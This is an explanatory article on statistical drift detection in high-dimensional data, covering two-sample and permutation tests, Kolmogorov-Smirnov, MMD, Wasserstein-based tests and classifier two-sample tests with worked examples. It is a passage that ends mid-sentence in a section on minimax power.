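# Learned drift detectors for high-dimensional data and how they can be attacked

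## What drift is and how a two-sample test detects it

A drift detector compares the data a system has received recently with a stored sample of earlier data, and raises an alarm when the two samples appear to come from different distributions. Operators of machine-learning systems use drift detectors because a model is trained on data from one period and then run on data from another. A new payment method may appear after a fraud model is trained, or a camera that supplies a model's images may age, and in either case the model keeps producing answers without an error message. Engineers also use drift detectors to monitor equipment directly, for instance to find leaks in a water network from pressure readings. Images, text and network traffic have hundreds or thousands of coordinates, and detectors for such data usually contain trained components such as classifiers, similarity functions,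 or the internal representations of neural networks. Anyone who can influence the incoming data may try to exploit those components, either to hide a real change or to trigger an alarm. Most of these detectors are based on an older statistical tool, the two-sample test.

The stored sample is called the reference window, and the recent sample is called the current window. The reference window comes from a distribution P and the current window from a distribution Q. Drift means that P and Q differ. *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer, 2023) gives a more general definition, in which every moment t has its own distribution and there is drift if two moments picked at random have different distributions with a probability above zero. The paper shows that this is equivalent to statistical dependence between the data and their time of arrival. Under this definition,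 P and Q are averages of the distributions at the moments each window covers.

Drift can be abrupt, incremental, gradual or recurring. In abrupt drift the distribution changes at one moment, and in incremental drift it moves smoothly from old to new. During gradual drift, some data still follow the old distribution while others follow the new one. In recurring drift an old distribution returns, as with seasonal changes. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026), a survey of detectors for labelled data streams, still uses these four terms.

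### Which changes show up without labels

Many inputs x have a label y, the answer that a model has to predict. We can factor the joint distribution of x and y in two ways, p(x, y) = p(x) p(y | x) = p(y) p(x | y), and in the usual kinds of drift one factor changes while the other stays the same. *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) describes two of them. Under covariate shift, the distribution of inputs changes from p(x) to q(x), and p(y | x) stays the same. Under label shift, the proportions of the labels change from p(y) to q(y), and the distribution of inputs within each class, p(x | y), stays the same. In a third kind, the relation of label to input, p(y | x), changes. Hinder and colleagues report that the literature usually calls this real drift and calls a change in p(x) virtual drift.

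Suppose that 10% of the patients whose chest X-rays reach a model have pneumonia, and that a certain shadow appears on 80% of the sick patients' images and 10% of the others. The shadow then appears on 17% of all images. If an epidemic raises the share of sick patients to 30%, it appears on 31%. This change can be detected without labels because p(x) is a mixture of the class distributions, and the mixture's weights have changed. (New weights can leave the mixture unchanged only if the class distributions are linearly dependent.) A new scanner that darkens every image would be covariate shift, which also changes the inputs. But if the hospital adopts a looser definition of pneumonia, the same images arrive in the same proportions and only the correct answers differ, so no test on unlabelled images can detect the change, however many images it has.

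So unlabelled data can expose only a change in p(x). An alarm does not necessarily mean that the model has become less accurate, because, as Rabanser and colleagues point out, distributions shift constantly in practice and many of these shifts do not reduce a model's accuracy.

### The two-sample test

A two-sample test checks whether the two samples are compatible with the null hypothesis that P = Q. It reduces them to a single number, the statistic, which tends to be larger the more the samples differ. The p-value is the probability of getting a statistic at least as large as the observed one if the null hypothesis holds. The operator fixes a significance level α in advance, often 5%, and the detector raises an alarm when the p-value is at most α. This level bounds the probability of a false alarm in a single test, but false alarms accumulate when the test is repeated on a stream. Power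 is the probability of an alarm when P and Q do differ.

To get a p-value one has to know how the statistic behaves when nothing has changed. A permutation test obtains this from the data themselves. Reddi, Ramdas and colleagues (2014), in *On the Decreasing Power of Kernel and Distance based Nonparametric Hypothesis Tests*, set out the steps:

1. Compute the statistic on the two windows as they are.
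2. Pool all the observations, shuffle them, and deal them out again into two groups of the original sizes.
3. Recompute the statistic on the new groups, and repeat many times.
4. Raise an alarm if the original statistic lies far enough out in the right tail of the recomputed ones.

Under the null hypothesis, chance alone determines which observation landed in which window, so every division of the pool is as likely as the one that occurred. This holds for independent observations but can fail for sensor readings taken a second apart, because neighbouring readings resemble each other.

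With small windows, one can do the test by hand. Suppose the reference window holds the values 1, 2 and 3, the current window holds 7, 8 and 9, and the statistic is the absolute difference between the two means, here 8 − 2 = 6. Six values can be split into two groups of three in 20 ways. Only two of these, the observed split and the same split with the groups swapped, give a difference as large as 6. The p-value is therefore 2/20 = 0.10, so the test raises no alarm at the 5% level, although the samples do not overlap at all. If we add a 4 to the reference window and a 10 to the current one, the difference between the means is still 6, but there are now 70 ways to split the eight values into two groups of four. Again only two are as extreme as the observed split, so the p-value is 2/70, or about 0.03, and the test raises an alarm.

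Two windows of 100 observations each can be pooled and split again in about 9 × 10⁵⁸ ways, so the program draws a few hundred or a few thousand of these splits at random.

The level limits the rate of false alarms whatever P looks like, but nothing comparable limits the rate of misses. Power depends on the size of the change and the size of the windows. For a bell-shaped variable whose mean moves by half a standard deviation, a conventional test at the 5% level needs about 63 observations per window to reach 80% power; for a move of a tenth of a standard deviation, it needs about 1,570. *A Kernel Two-Sample Test* (Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues, 2012) shows that changes other than small shifts of the mean can also be hard to detect. Its example uses a distribution Q that picks at random from a list of m² observations drawn from P, where m is the sample size. Q differs from P because it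 can produce only the values on that list. But about 60% of the time, m draws from Q contain no repeats, and they are then indistinguishable from m fresh draws from P. No test can overcome this at a fixed sample size, so a detector can have high power only against particular kinds of change.

### Kolmogorov-Smirnov, one coordinate at a time

For a single numerical variable the usual choice is the Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) test. For each value z, take the fraction of the reference window at or below z and the corresponding fraction of the current window. The statistic is the largest gap between the two fractions at any z:

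$$Z = \sup_z \left| \hat F_P(z) - \hat F_Q(z) \right|$$

In the example with three values in each sample, all three reference values are below 5 and none of the current values are, so Z has its maximum value, 1. For continuous data, the distribution of Z under the null hypothesis does not depend on P, so a program can calculate the p-value from a formula instead of using permutations.

An input with K coordinates needs K such tests, and the chance of a false alarm grows with the number of tests. If 32 independent coordinates each have a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is about 81%. The Bonferroni correction therefore raises an alarm only when the smallest of the K p-values is below α/K, which is about 0.0016 for 32 coordinates at α = 0.05. Rabanser and colleagues chose it because it holds without any assumption about how the coordinates depend on each other, though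 it loses some power. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, so a test on the raw pixels would raise an alarm only if at least one value had a p-value below 0.000016.

The more serious defect is that these tests compare each coordinate separately. Consider two switches, each either 0 or 1. Under P they always agree, with (0, 0) and (1, 1) equally likely. Under Q they always disagree, with (0, 1) and (1, 0) equally likely. P and Q have no outcome in common, so a single pair is enough to tell which distribution produced it. But each switch is 1 half the time under both distributions, so a per-coordinate test cannot detect the difference, however much data it has. Such a test also misses a change in the correlation between two bell-shaped variables from +0.9 to −0.9 if the mean and spread of each stay the same.

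In this example, the sum of the two switches would distinguish P from Q, since it is 0 or 2 under P and always 1 under Q. Testing such combinations along randomly chosen directions is a known remedy, though according to Hinder and colleagues it does not perform well in practice. The gap also matters for security. *Adversarial Attacks for Drift Detection* (Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer, 2025) lists the feature-wise KS test among the detectors for which one can construct drift that goes unnoticed.

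### Maximum mean discrepancy

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares all coordinates jointly. It needs a kernel, a function k(x, y) that measures how similar two inputs are. The most common one is the Gaussian kernel

$$k(x, y) = \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert x - y\rVert^2}{\gamma^2}\right)$$

which is 1 for identical inputs and falls towards 0 as they move apart, at a rate that the width γ determines. Gretton and colleagues define MMD as the largest difference between the average of f under P and the average of f under Q, over all functions f in a certain class of smooth functions that the kernel generates. If some function in the class is on average high on reference data and low on current data, the distributions differ. The search for the best f has an exact solution, and it leaves only average similarities:

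$$\mathrm{MMD}^2(P, Q) = \mathbb{E}\,k(x, x') + \mathbb{E}\,k(y, y') - 2\,\mathbb{E}\,k(x, y)$$

Here x and x′ are independent draws from P, and y and y′ are independent draws from Q. MMD² adds the average similarity of pairs within each window and subtracts that of pairs across windows. With the Gaussian kernel, MMD is zero only if P = Q. Not every kernel has this property. For example, a polynomial kernel of degree two cannot separate distributions that share their mean and variance. For the two switches, with γ = 1, the average similarity is 0.57 within each distribution and 0.37 between them, so MMD² is about 0.40, even though there was no difference for the per-coordinate tests to detect.

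From a reference window of m inputs and a current window of n, the unbiased estimate is

$$\widehat{\mathrm{MMD}}{}^2_u = \frac{1}{m(m-1)}\sum_{i \neq j} k(x_i, x_j) + \frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i \neq j} k(y_i, y_j) - \frac{2}{mn}\sum_{i,j} k(x_i, y_j)$$

The estimate leaves out the similarity of each input to itself, which would push the result upwards, so it can be slightly negative when P and Q are equal. The amount of computation grows with the square of the number of inputs, because every pair needs a kernel value. A permutation test then gives the p-value and can reuse the same table of similarities for every shuffle.

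The kernel width γ still has to be chosen. If γ is tiny, every input resembles only itself, and if γ is huge, all inputs resemble each other equally; MMD vanishes at both extremes. As a compromise, Gretton and colleagues set γ to the median distance between points in the pooled sample, which they call a heuristic. *Finite-Sample Unbiased Variance of MMD under Unbalanced Sampling* (2026) still gives this rule as a common choice. For the samples 1, 2, 3 and 7, 8, 9, the median distance is 5 and the estimate of MMD² is 1.33. The permutation p-value is again 0.10, because even with a better statistic there are only 20 ways to divide the six values into two groups of three.

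### Why a fixed kernel loses power in high dimension

For some time MMD had a reputation for working well on high-dimensional data, and some results supported it. Gretton and colleagues compared gene-expression data from healthy and tumour tissue, with 12,600 measurements per sample and only 25 samples of each tissue type. Their permutation-type test missed the difference in 1% of repetitions. They also proved that the error of the MMD estimate shrinks with sample size at a rate that does not depend on the dimension.

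Reddi and colleagues (usually cited as Ramdas and others, 2015) argue that this reputation rested on two confusions. The first is between estimating MMD and deciding whether it is zero. Estimates can be equally accurate in any number of dimensions, but MMD itself can shrink as dimensions are added until it is smaller than the estimation error. The second concerns simulations of the effect of dimension. These must specify how the change between P and Q grows as coordinates are added, and that choice can produce any result. In a well-known simulation by Gretton's group, power hardly fell with dimension, but the mean shifted by 1 in every coordinate, so each new coordinate added evidence of the change.

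Reddi and colleagues propose to keep the Kullback-Leibler divergence constant instead. This is a measure from information theory of how much evidence an average observation carries for one distribution over another. For bell-shaped data with unit variance, moving the mean by 1 in a single coordinate, and adding only unchanged coordinates after that, satisfies the condition. Under this rule the power of the MMD test fell with dimension at every kernel width they tried. With the median rule, and a shift of the mean by δ in data with variance σ² in each of d coordinates, they obtain approximately

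$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 \approx \frac{\delta^2}{e\,\sigma^2\,(d + 2)}$$

For δ = σ = 1, that is about 0.03 in ten dimensions and 0.0004 in a thousand. A much narrower kernel makes the decline exponential, and a wider one makes it somewhat steeper than 1/d. The median rule gave the best of the widths compared for bell-shaped data. For data from the more sharply peaked Laplace distribution, with a matching kernel, the median width was far from the best, and MMD² at that width fell exponentially with dimension.

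A fixed Gaussian kernel gives every coordinate the same weight, so noise in 999 coordinates hides the shift in the remaining one. In a thousand dimensions, the squared distance between two unrelated inputs with unit variance is about 2,000, with a standard deviation of about 89 across pairs. The shift adds only 1 to the squared distance between an old and a new input.

The paper presents its result as a first step, with a full formal treatment still to come, and *A New Framework for Distance and Kernel-based Metrics in High Dimensions* (2019) likewise called the high-dimensional behaviour of such tests largely unexplored. The calculations are also for distributions with independent coordinates, and the pixels of an image are not independent. Gretton's tissue data show that a fixed kernel can detect a change in thousands of dimensions if the change affects enough of them. A fixed kernel tends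 to miss changes confined to a few directions, which is why the input's dimension is reduced first or the kernel is trained.

### Drift detection and outlier detection

Outlier detection tests whether a single input is unusual, while drift detection tests whether a whole window of inputs is. Gretton and colleagues treat outlier detection as a special case of drift detection, a two-sample test in which one sample has a single member. In a permutation test, that member can trade places with each of the n reference values, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1), and only an input more extreme than almost all of the reference window can reach the 5% level.

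Drift and outliers can each occur without the other. In the epidemic example, every X-ray is of a familiar kind, so an outlier detector would pass them all, but the mixture has changed a great deal. Conversely, if one image in a thousand is corrupt in both windows, there are outliers but no drift. Rabanser and colleagues therefore say that their method cannot decide whether any given input belongs to the reference distribution.

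Some detectors nevertheless use outlier scores to detect drift, averaging the score over the current window and raising an alarm when the average rises. Hinder and colleagues advise against this for monitoring because such scores are only loosely linked to drift. For instance, if the new data are concentrated in the most typical part of the old range, the distribution has changed but the average outlier score falls.

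## Optimal transport as a measure of drift, and its cost in high dimension

Optimal transport compares two distributions by the least work it takes to turn one into the other. If P and Q are two heaps of earth with the same total mass, a transport plan lists how much earth to carry from each place x in the first heap to each place y in the second. The Wasserstein distance is the cost of the cheapest plan π:

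$$W_p(P, Q) = \left( \inf_{\pi} \int \lVert x - y \rVert^p \, d\pi(x, y) \right)^{1/p}$$

With p = 1, the usual choice, this is the average distance that a unit of mass travels.

On a line, the optimal plan for two windows of equal size pairs their values in sorted order. For the windows 1, 2, 3 and 7, 8, 9, every value moves by 6, so the distance is 6. Replacing 7, 8, 9 with 107, 108, 109 raises the distance to 106. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic is 1 in both cases. With the kernel width kept at 5, the estimate of MMD² rises only from 1.33 to 1.85, because similarities between the windows cannot fall below zero.

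The distance W₁ also has a second, equivalent form, its dual, which Weed and Bach (2017), in *Sharp asymptotic and finite-sample rates of convergence of empirical measures*, give as

$$W_1(P, Q) = \sup_{f \,\in\, \mathrm{Lip}_1} \left| \mathbb{E}_P f(x) - \mathbb{E}_Q f(y) \right|$$

Here f ranges over the 1-Lipschitz functions, whose values at two points never differ by more than the distance between the points. In the example, f(x) = x is the best choice, with averages of 2 and 8 that differ by 6. MMD has the same form with a different class of functions. A function that separates the two samples in this way is called a critic or witness, and a neural network can be trained as one.

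The Wasserstein distance is attractive for drift detection because it is measured in the units of the data. Lee, Kim and Park (2026), in *Minimax Wasserstein Testing under Differential Privacy*, point out that the more common ℓ₁ and ℓ₂ distances compare probabilities at each value separately, so they treat a move to a neighbouring value the same as a move across the whole range. The Wasserstein distance also stays informative when the two windows have no values in common, whereas the Kullback-Leibler divergence is then infinite.

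Because W₁ depends on how far values move, a rare fault can make it large without appearing in the sample. Suppose a fault shifts one sensor reading in a thousand by 10,000 units. W₁ is then 10, but a window of 100 readings has a 90% chance of containing no faulty reading. Lee and colleagues use this construction to prove that, if the data are unbounded and the distributions are otherwise unrestricted, no test can guarantee to detect even a very large Wasserstein distance.

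### The cost in data

A detector has only samples, so it computes the distance between two finite windows. Richard Dudley showed in the 1960s that, for bounded data with a density in d > 2 dimensions, the expected distance between a sample of n points and its source distribution shrinks as n^(−1/d) (recounted by Weed and Bach). Halving the error therefore takes 2^d times as much data, which is about 1,000 times as much in ten dimensions and about 10³⁰ times as much in a hundred.

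In high dimension, the empirical transport distance between two samples from the same distribution can be large because the sample points are sparse. Balls of equal radius around n sample points in d dimensions need a radius of order n^(−1/d) to cover half of the distribution. With a smaller radius, at least half of the mass lies outside the balls and has to travel further than that radius to reach any sample point. This holds even for the best possible choice of n points. In a 100-dimensional cube with sides of length 1, the nearest of 1,000 random points to another random point is usually more than 3 units away. Two windows of 1,000 inputs from the uniform distribution on this cube would thus have an empirical distance above 3, although the true distance is 0.

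*On the Minimax Optimality of Estimating the Wasserstein Metric* (2019) proves that estimating W₁ between two unknown distributions is almost as hard as estimating the distributions themselves to the same accuracy, so a better estimator can gain at most a logarithmic factor.

### Does slow estimation make a weak test?

*Two-sample Test using Projected Wasserstein Distance* (2020) attributes the falling power of Wasserstein tests in high dimension to this slow convergence. But a permutation test keeps its false-positive rate at the chosen level for any sample size, however poor the estimate of the distance, and most of the estimation error is a bias that also affects the distances between shuffled windows. Each input has 1/n of the mass, so replacing one changes W₁ by at most the diameter of the data divided by n. The estimate's random fluctuations are therefore of order 1/√n in any dimension,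 and Weed and Bach prove that the distance stays close to its expected value.

With W₂, the version that uses squared distances, a signal can remain detectable despite a large bias. Adding the same vector s to every current input adds ‖s‖² to the squared distance between the windows, apart from a small random term, because the cross terms have the same sum for every pairing. In the cube, a shift of 0.1 in each of the 100 coordinates adds about 1 to the squared distance, whatever the bias.

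Detecting drift takes less data than estimating the distance, but in the worst case the data needed still grows exponentially with dimension. A test with n draws usually cannot distinguish P from the distribution that picks from a list of n² earlier draws from P. By Dudley's result, the distance between the two is of order n^(−2/d), so no test can reliably detect every drift of that size. Even at this limit, halving the smallest detectable distance would take 2^(d/2) times the data, which is 32 times in ten dimensions and about 10¹⁵ times in a hundred. Tran and Schreuder (2025), in *Minimax-Optimal Two-Sample Test with Sliced Wasserstein*, likewise report that the detectable distance scales as n^(−c/d) with c above 1. The worst case is a drift in very fine detail, which MMD or a trained classifier would also miss. A shift of the whole distribution is far easier to detect.

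Real data may also have fewer effective dimensions than coordinates. Weed and Bach show that the rate at which the error falls depends on the dimension of the set where the data lie, so images near a five-dimensional surface would need about 32 times the data to halve the error, however many pixels they have. If the data only lie close to such a surface, the faster rate holds up to a limited sample size, which is about 40 million when the diameter of the data is scaled to 1 and the deviation from the surface is at most 0.01. The rate can be faster still for data in tight clusters. For ten clusters of radius 0.01, the bound on the error halves with every fourfold increase in data until the sample size reaches 25,000.

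### The cost in computation

Computing the exact distance between two windows of n inputs requires solving a linear program with one unknown for each pair of inputs, one from each window, so windows of 1,000 inputs give a million unknowns. The running time of standard exact solvers grows roughly with the cube of n. A permutation test takes even longer because it requires solving a new optimisation problem after every shuffle, whereas MMD reuses one table of similarities. For one-dimensional data, sorting the inputs is enough to compute the distance, and the sliced distance described below uses this fact.

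### Regularised, sliced and projected distances

Entropic regularisation adds a penalty, with weight ε, on plans that send each point's mass to only a few destinations. Sinkhorn's algorithm can then find the best plan. It starts from a table with the entry exp(−cost/ε) for each pair of reference and current inputs. It rescales each row to sum to the mass of its reference input, then each column to sum to the mass of its current input, and repeats until both sets of sums are right. Each pass takes about n² steps.

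The blurred plan has a positive cost even between a distribution and itself. *Learning Generative Models with Sinkhorn Divergences* (2017) corrects for this with the formula

$$\bar W_\varepsilon(P, Q) = 2\,W_\varepsilon(P, Q) - W_\varepsilon(P, P) - W_\varepsilon(Q, Q)$$

where W_ε is the transport cost under the regularised plan. *Sample Complexity of Sinkhorn divergences* (2018) proves that the estimation error of such divergences falls as 1/√n, as it does for MMD, but with a constant that depends on 1/ε. Strong regularisation therefore gives quick convergence to a quantity that is less like transport. If the penalty dominates, the best plan pairs inputs independently, and the formula becomes twice the average cost between the windows minus the average costs within them. With ordinary distance as the cost, this is the energy distance, a form of MMD. Ramdas, García Trillos and Cuturi (2015),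 in *On Wasserstein Two Sample Testing and Related Families of Nonparametric Tests*, use a smoothed Wasserstein distance to connect the two families. Other penalties can give plans with fewer non-zero entries, and *Stability and Sample Complexity of Divergence Regularized Optimal Transport* (2022) set out to extend the sampling results to them.

The sliced distance is the average of the one-dimensional distances along many random directions, each computed by sorting the projected data. In the earlier two-switch example, the distance is zero along either axis, 0.71 along the diagonal, and 0.37 on average over all directions.

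Tran and Schreuder combined the sliced Wasserstein distance with a permutation test. In 2,000 repetitions with undrifted samples of 50 points in 60 dimensions, the false-alarm rate was between 4.8% and 5.0%. They also proved that the test can detect distances of order 1/√n, where n is the sample size, provided the number of directions grows with n, and that no test can improve on this rate. But the rate applies to the sliced distance, which shrinks as the dimension grows, even if the shift in the data stays the same size. A shift of the mean by δ in d dimensions has an average length of about 0.8δ/√d along a random direction, or 0.08δ when d is 100. Treating the rate as if it applied to the shift itself would repeat the confusion that Reddi and colleagues found in claims about MMD.

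The experiments fit this pattern. When the variance changed in two of 60 coordinates, the sliced test was about as good as MMD with a Gaussian or Laplace kernel, and a projected test was better. The sliced test clearly beat Gaussian MMD at telling points on a sphere from points throughout a ball in five dimensions, and it could tell images of handwritten sixes from a mixture with 15% nines. When the mean shifted, however, it had less power than all three versions of MMD, including one that compares only means. Using more directions raised its power but made it slower.

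A projected distance searches for the directions in which the windows differ most, whereas slicing averages over all directions. *Two-sample Test using Projected Wasserstein Distance* uses linear projections, and *Two-Sample Test with Kernel Projected Wasserstein Distance* (2021) extends the search to nonlinear ones. By chance, the search can find a direction that separates two samples even when they come from the same distribution. The test must therefore either repeat the search for every shuffle or evaluate the chosen directions on data not used to choose them.

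### The neural Wasserstein test

Hu and Lin (2026), in *Neural Wasserstein Two-Sample Tests*, take the second course. Their test has four steps:

1. Split each window at random into a fitting half and a testing half.
2. On the fitting halves, search for k perpendicular directions along which the Wasserstein distance between the projected samples is largest. The algorithm alternates between solving the exact transport problem for the current directions and adjusting the directions.
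3. Train a neural network on the projected fitting data as a critic, so that its average output differs as much as possible between the two samples.
4. On the testing halves, compute the difference between the critic's averages and divide it by its estimated standard deviation.

Training the directions and the critic together often gave poor power, so Hu and Lin train them in separate steps. To avoid choosing k in advance, they run the procedure with each combination of k = 1, 5 and 10 and three strengths of a sparsity penalty. They then remove the correlations among the nine results and take the largest absolute value. If the distribution has not changed, this maximum behaves in large samples like the largest absolute value of nine independent standard normal variables, so the 5% threshold is about 2.77. The test needs no permutations, but its level is approximate.

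The sparsity penalty favours directions that involve few of the original coordinates. The power theorem shows why this matters. Without a penalty, the probability of an alarm tends to 1 if the largest distance between k-dimensional projections exceeds a constant times

$$R_n = \sqrt{kd}\,(\log dn)^{3/2} \left\{ n^{-\frac{1}{k+2}} + \sqrt{\tfrac{kd}{n}} + n^{-\frac{2}{k+2}} \log n + \tfrac{kd \log n}{n} \right\}$$

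where n is the total number of inputs in both windows. The exponents contain k, the number of directions, instead of d. The dimension of the data still enters through the factors kd. If the projection may have only s non-zero entries, ks replaces kd everywhere, and d remains only inside a logarithm.

The theorem describes how power grows with the data, but it cannot explain the results at the sample sizes in the experiments. For 500 inputs in 500 dimensions and k = 1, R_n is about 7,000, or about 12 if the direction has a single non-zero entry. At that size, Hu and Lin's test often detected a simulated mean shift with a length of only 0.65.

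The simulations used 250 inputs per window and a 5% significance level. When the mean or variance changed, most of the difference was in the first coordinate. When the shape changed, five coordinates lost their two-cluster distribution but kept their mean and variance. When the dependence changed, 60 coordinates became correlated within each cluster, but every coordinate kept its own distribution. The table gives the percentage of repetitions in which each test raised an alarm. The deep kernel is computed on the features of a trained network. The kernel witness test learns one separating function on half of the data and compares its averages on the other half.

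| Change | Dimension | Neural Wasserstein | MMD | MMD, deep kernel | Kernel witness | Projected Wasserstein |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 60 | 91.0 | 91.2 | 38.0 | 74.2 | 69.2 |
| Mean | 500 | 67.6 | 34.2 | 11.8 | 16.6 | 14.0 |
| Variance | 60 | 99.8 | 95.8 | 87.8 | 98.4 | 100 |
| Variance | 500 | 100 | 6.8 | 7.8 | 14.6 | 50.4 |
| Shape | 60 | 100 | 99.6 | 99.8 | 100 | 100 |
| Shape | 500 | 99.8 | 7.6 | 8.8 | 97.2 | 11.6 |
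| Dependence | 60 | 100 | 94.0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Dependence | 500 | 100 | 4.8 | 6.2 | 98.4 | 14.2 |

Ordinary MMD was nearly as good as the neural test in 60 dimensions, but in 500 dimensions it detected three of the four changes little more often than it would raise false alarms. Replacing the penalty with a strict limit on the number of non-zero entries raised the neural test's power against the mean shift in 500 dimensions from 67.6% to 93.4%. Its false-alarm rate was then 5.8% for bell-shaped data and 7.0% for the two-cluster data. MMD, whose permutation test has an exact level, also reached 7.0% in one of these settings, so the excess over the nominal level may be simulation noise.

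The simulations in 500 dimensions suit the method because each change was wholly or mostly in a minority of the coordinates, and two of the changes were almost entirely in a single coordinate. They do not show how the test compares with others when a drift affects all coordinates a little. Hu and Lin also did not compare it with a classifier two-sample test, which checks whether a trained classifier can tell the windows apart on held-out data. On real data, DNA measurements for 207 genes from 511 lower-grade and 150 high-grade brain tumours, the test gave a p-value below 0.001, but this was not a hard case because the average values of many genes differed visibly between the groups.

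### Replacement or approximation

During training, the neural test approximates optimal transport. It solves exact transport problems to find its directions and uses its critic in place of the best 1-Lipschitz function in the dual form. If the critic is 1-Lipschitz, the expected difference between its averages on held-out data cannot exceed W₁, so it is a lower bound on how far the data have moved. Hu and Lin encourage this property with spectral normalisation, which rescales the network's weights to limit how fast its output can change.

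The test replaces the distance as the decision rule. Dividing by the standard deviation removes the units, so the alarm depends only on whether the critic separates the windows more than chance would. Hu and Lin's test adds a trained critic and sparse directions to the projected Wasserstein test, and these seem to matter more for power than the choice of distance. The kernel witness test, which involves no transport, detected the changes of shape and dependence in 500 dimensions more than 97% of the time, while the projected Wasserstein test, with three directions and no sparsity, detected them less than 15% of the time.

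To measure how far the data moved, an operator can also compute the exact Wasserstein distance between the testing halves along the learned directions. With one direction, this only requires sorting, and the result is again in the units of the data.

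## Testing for drift with a trained classifier

Hu and Lin's critic gives each input a score whose average differs between the two windows. A simpler option is the classifier two-sample test (C2ST), which uses an ordinary classifier instead. Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016), in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, trace the idea to work by Jerome Friedman in 2003. For windows of equal size the test has five steps:

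1. Label every reference input 0 and every current input 1.
2. Shuffle the labelled inputs and divide them into a training part and a held-out part.
3. Train a classifier on the training part. Its output f(x), between 0 and 1, estimates the probability that x comes from the current window.
4. Predict the label of each held-out input, 1 if f(x) is above ½ and 0 otherwise, and compute the fraction of correct predictions.
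5. Raise an alarm if this accuracy is further above ½ than chance would explain.

In the example of the two switches, a classifier that has learned to compare the switches predicts every held-out label correctly. Five held-out pairs are enough to raise an alarm at the 5% level, because random guessing would get all five labels right with a probability of 1/32, or about 3%.

Lopez-Paz and Oquab used a network with one hidden layer of 20 units. One task was to distinguish machine-learning papers on different topics by their words. At a significance level of 1%, the C2ST had a power of 100% for all five pairs of topics, while the power of MMD ranged from 88% to 100%. When both samples came from the same topic, the C2ST falsely detected a difference in 0.2% of repetitions.

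The classifier can also help an operator see what has changed. The held-out inputs with the highest f(x) are the least typical of the reference window, and its accuracy is easier to interpret than an MMD value. For photographs of positive and negative facial expressions, the weights in the network's first layer were most distinctive at the eyebrows, smile lines and lips.

### Why held-out data keep the level correct

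If nothing has changed, the labels have no relation to the inputs, and training ends before the held-out labels are used. Each prediction is therefore correct with probability ½, and the number of correct predictions among n held-out inputs follows a binomial distribution. This is true whether the network is well trained, has memorised its training data, or gives random answers. Bad training makes the test miss real changes, but it does not produce extra false alarms. With 200 held-out inputs and a 5% significance level, the alarm requires at least 113 correct predictions, which happens by chance about 4% of the time.

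The binomial calculation treats the held-out labels as independent coin tosses. If the held-out part contains exactly 100 inputs from each window, the number of correct predictions can vary less than the calculation assumes. For example, a classifier that predicts "current" for everything is correct exactly 100 times. The binomial test is then too cautious and has less power to detect drift. Windows of unequal size can instead make the test report drift when there is none. If nine tenths of the data are reference inputs, a classifier that always predicts "reference" is 90% accurate even without drift.

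A permutation test solves both problems. Ramdas, Singh and Wasserman (2016), in *Classification Accuracy as a Proxy for Two Sample Testing*, describe one version that keeps the trained classifier and shuffles only the held-out labels, and another that shuffles all the data and trains a new classifier each time. They prefer the second because it tests whether any classifier could have learned a difference, but they expect the results to be nearly the same and offer no formal analysis. Both versions keep the false-alarm rate at the chosen level, but the first requires only one training run, while the second requires hundreds.

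As with the earlier tests, the guarantee requires independent observations. A network that has memorised some frames of a video can correctly label neighbouring held-out frames, even if the camera's long-run distribution has not changed. The guarantee also fails if the operator tries several classifiers and reports the one with the best held-out accuracy. Lopez-Paz and Oquab note that the operator can choose freely among classifiers within the training part, for instance by cross-validation. Repeating the test on a stream needs a further correction, which sequential versions provide.

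### How much accuracy the test needs

Let the classifier's true accuracy be ½ + ε, and let n be the number of held-out inputs. For large n, the measured accuracy is approximately normal. Without drift, its mean is ½ and its variance is 1/(4n), so the threshold for an alarm at level α is

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{z_\alpha}{2\sqrt{n}}$$

where z_α is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability α (1.645 for 5%). With drift, the mean is ½ + ε and the variance is (½ + ε)(½ − ε)/n, or (¼ − ε²)/n. The probability that the measured accuracy exceeds the threshold is then

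$$\text{power} \approx \Phi\left(\frac{\varepsilon\sqrt{n} - z_\alpha/2}{\sqrt{1/4 - \varepsilon^2}}\right)$$

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. This is the power formula of Lopez-Paz and Oquab.

If a classifier's true accuracy is 56%, then ε = 0.06. With 200 held-out inputs, the numerator is 0.8485 − 0.8224 = 0.0261 and the denominator is 0.496, so the power is Φ(0.05), or about 52%. With 1,000 held-out inputs, the numerator rises to 1.075 and the power to Φ(2.17), or about 98%. The formula is an approximation that uses a continuous distribution for the number of correct predictions, which is always a whole number. An exact binomial test on 200 inputs has a power of about 47%.

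A weak classifier can thus be enough for a strong test, but the test needs far more data as the accuracy approaches 50%. Reaching 80% power takes about 430 held-out inputs at 56% accuracy, about 1,700 at 53%, and more than 15,000 at 51%. The dimension of the data is not in the formula but matters through ε, because a classifier usually needs more training data to reach a given accuracy when there are more coordinates.

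### Dividing the data between training and testing

Training on more of the data raises ε but leaves fewer inputs for the test. The best split depends on the classifier. A flexible classifier can learn a complicated change that a simple one may miss, but it needs more training data.

Ramdas and colleagues study a case in which the trade-off can be calculated. P and Q are bell-shaped distributions in d dimensions with the same, known covariance, and only the mean shifts. The classifier is Fisher's linear discriminant, which projects each input onto the estimated difference between the means and checks which side of the midpoint it falls on. Let Ψ be the distance between the means in standard deviations. After training on m inputs from each window, the expected accuracy is approximately

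$$\Phi\left(\frac{\Psi}{2}\cdot\frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + 2d/(m\Psi^2)}}\right)$$

Suppose that Ψ is 1, the data have 1,000 dimensions, and each window holds 400 inputs. With the exact means, the discriminant would be correct 69% of the time. Combining the two formulas gives the following results for a test at the 5% level:

| Share of data used for training | Expected accuracy | Held-out inputs, both windows | Approximate power |
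|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 53% | 720 | 44% |
| 50% | 56% | 400 | 78% |
| 90% | 58% | 80 | 40% |

In this example, the most accurate classifier gives the weakest test. For weak shifts in high dimension, splitting the data equally between training and testing is best in this model. If the windows are large enough for the classifier to approach its best accuracy after training on a small part of the data, it is better to hold out more than half for testing.

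### How close accuracy comes to the best possible test

Training a classifier seems a roundabout way to get a yes-or-no answer, so one might expect it to waste a lot of data. Ramdas and colleagues compared the discriminant's accuracy with the minimax power, the highest power that any test can guarantee against all mean shifts of a given size. For n inputs per window and a weak shift, the minimax power is approximately

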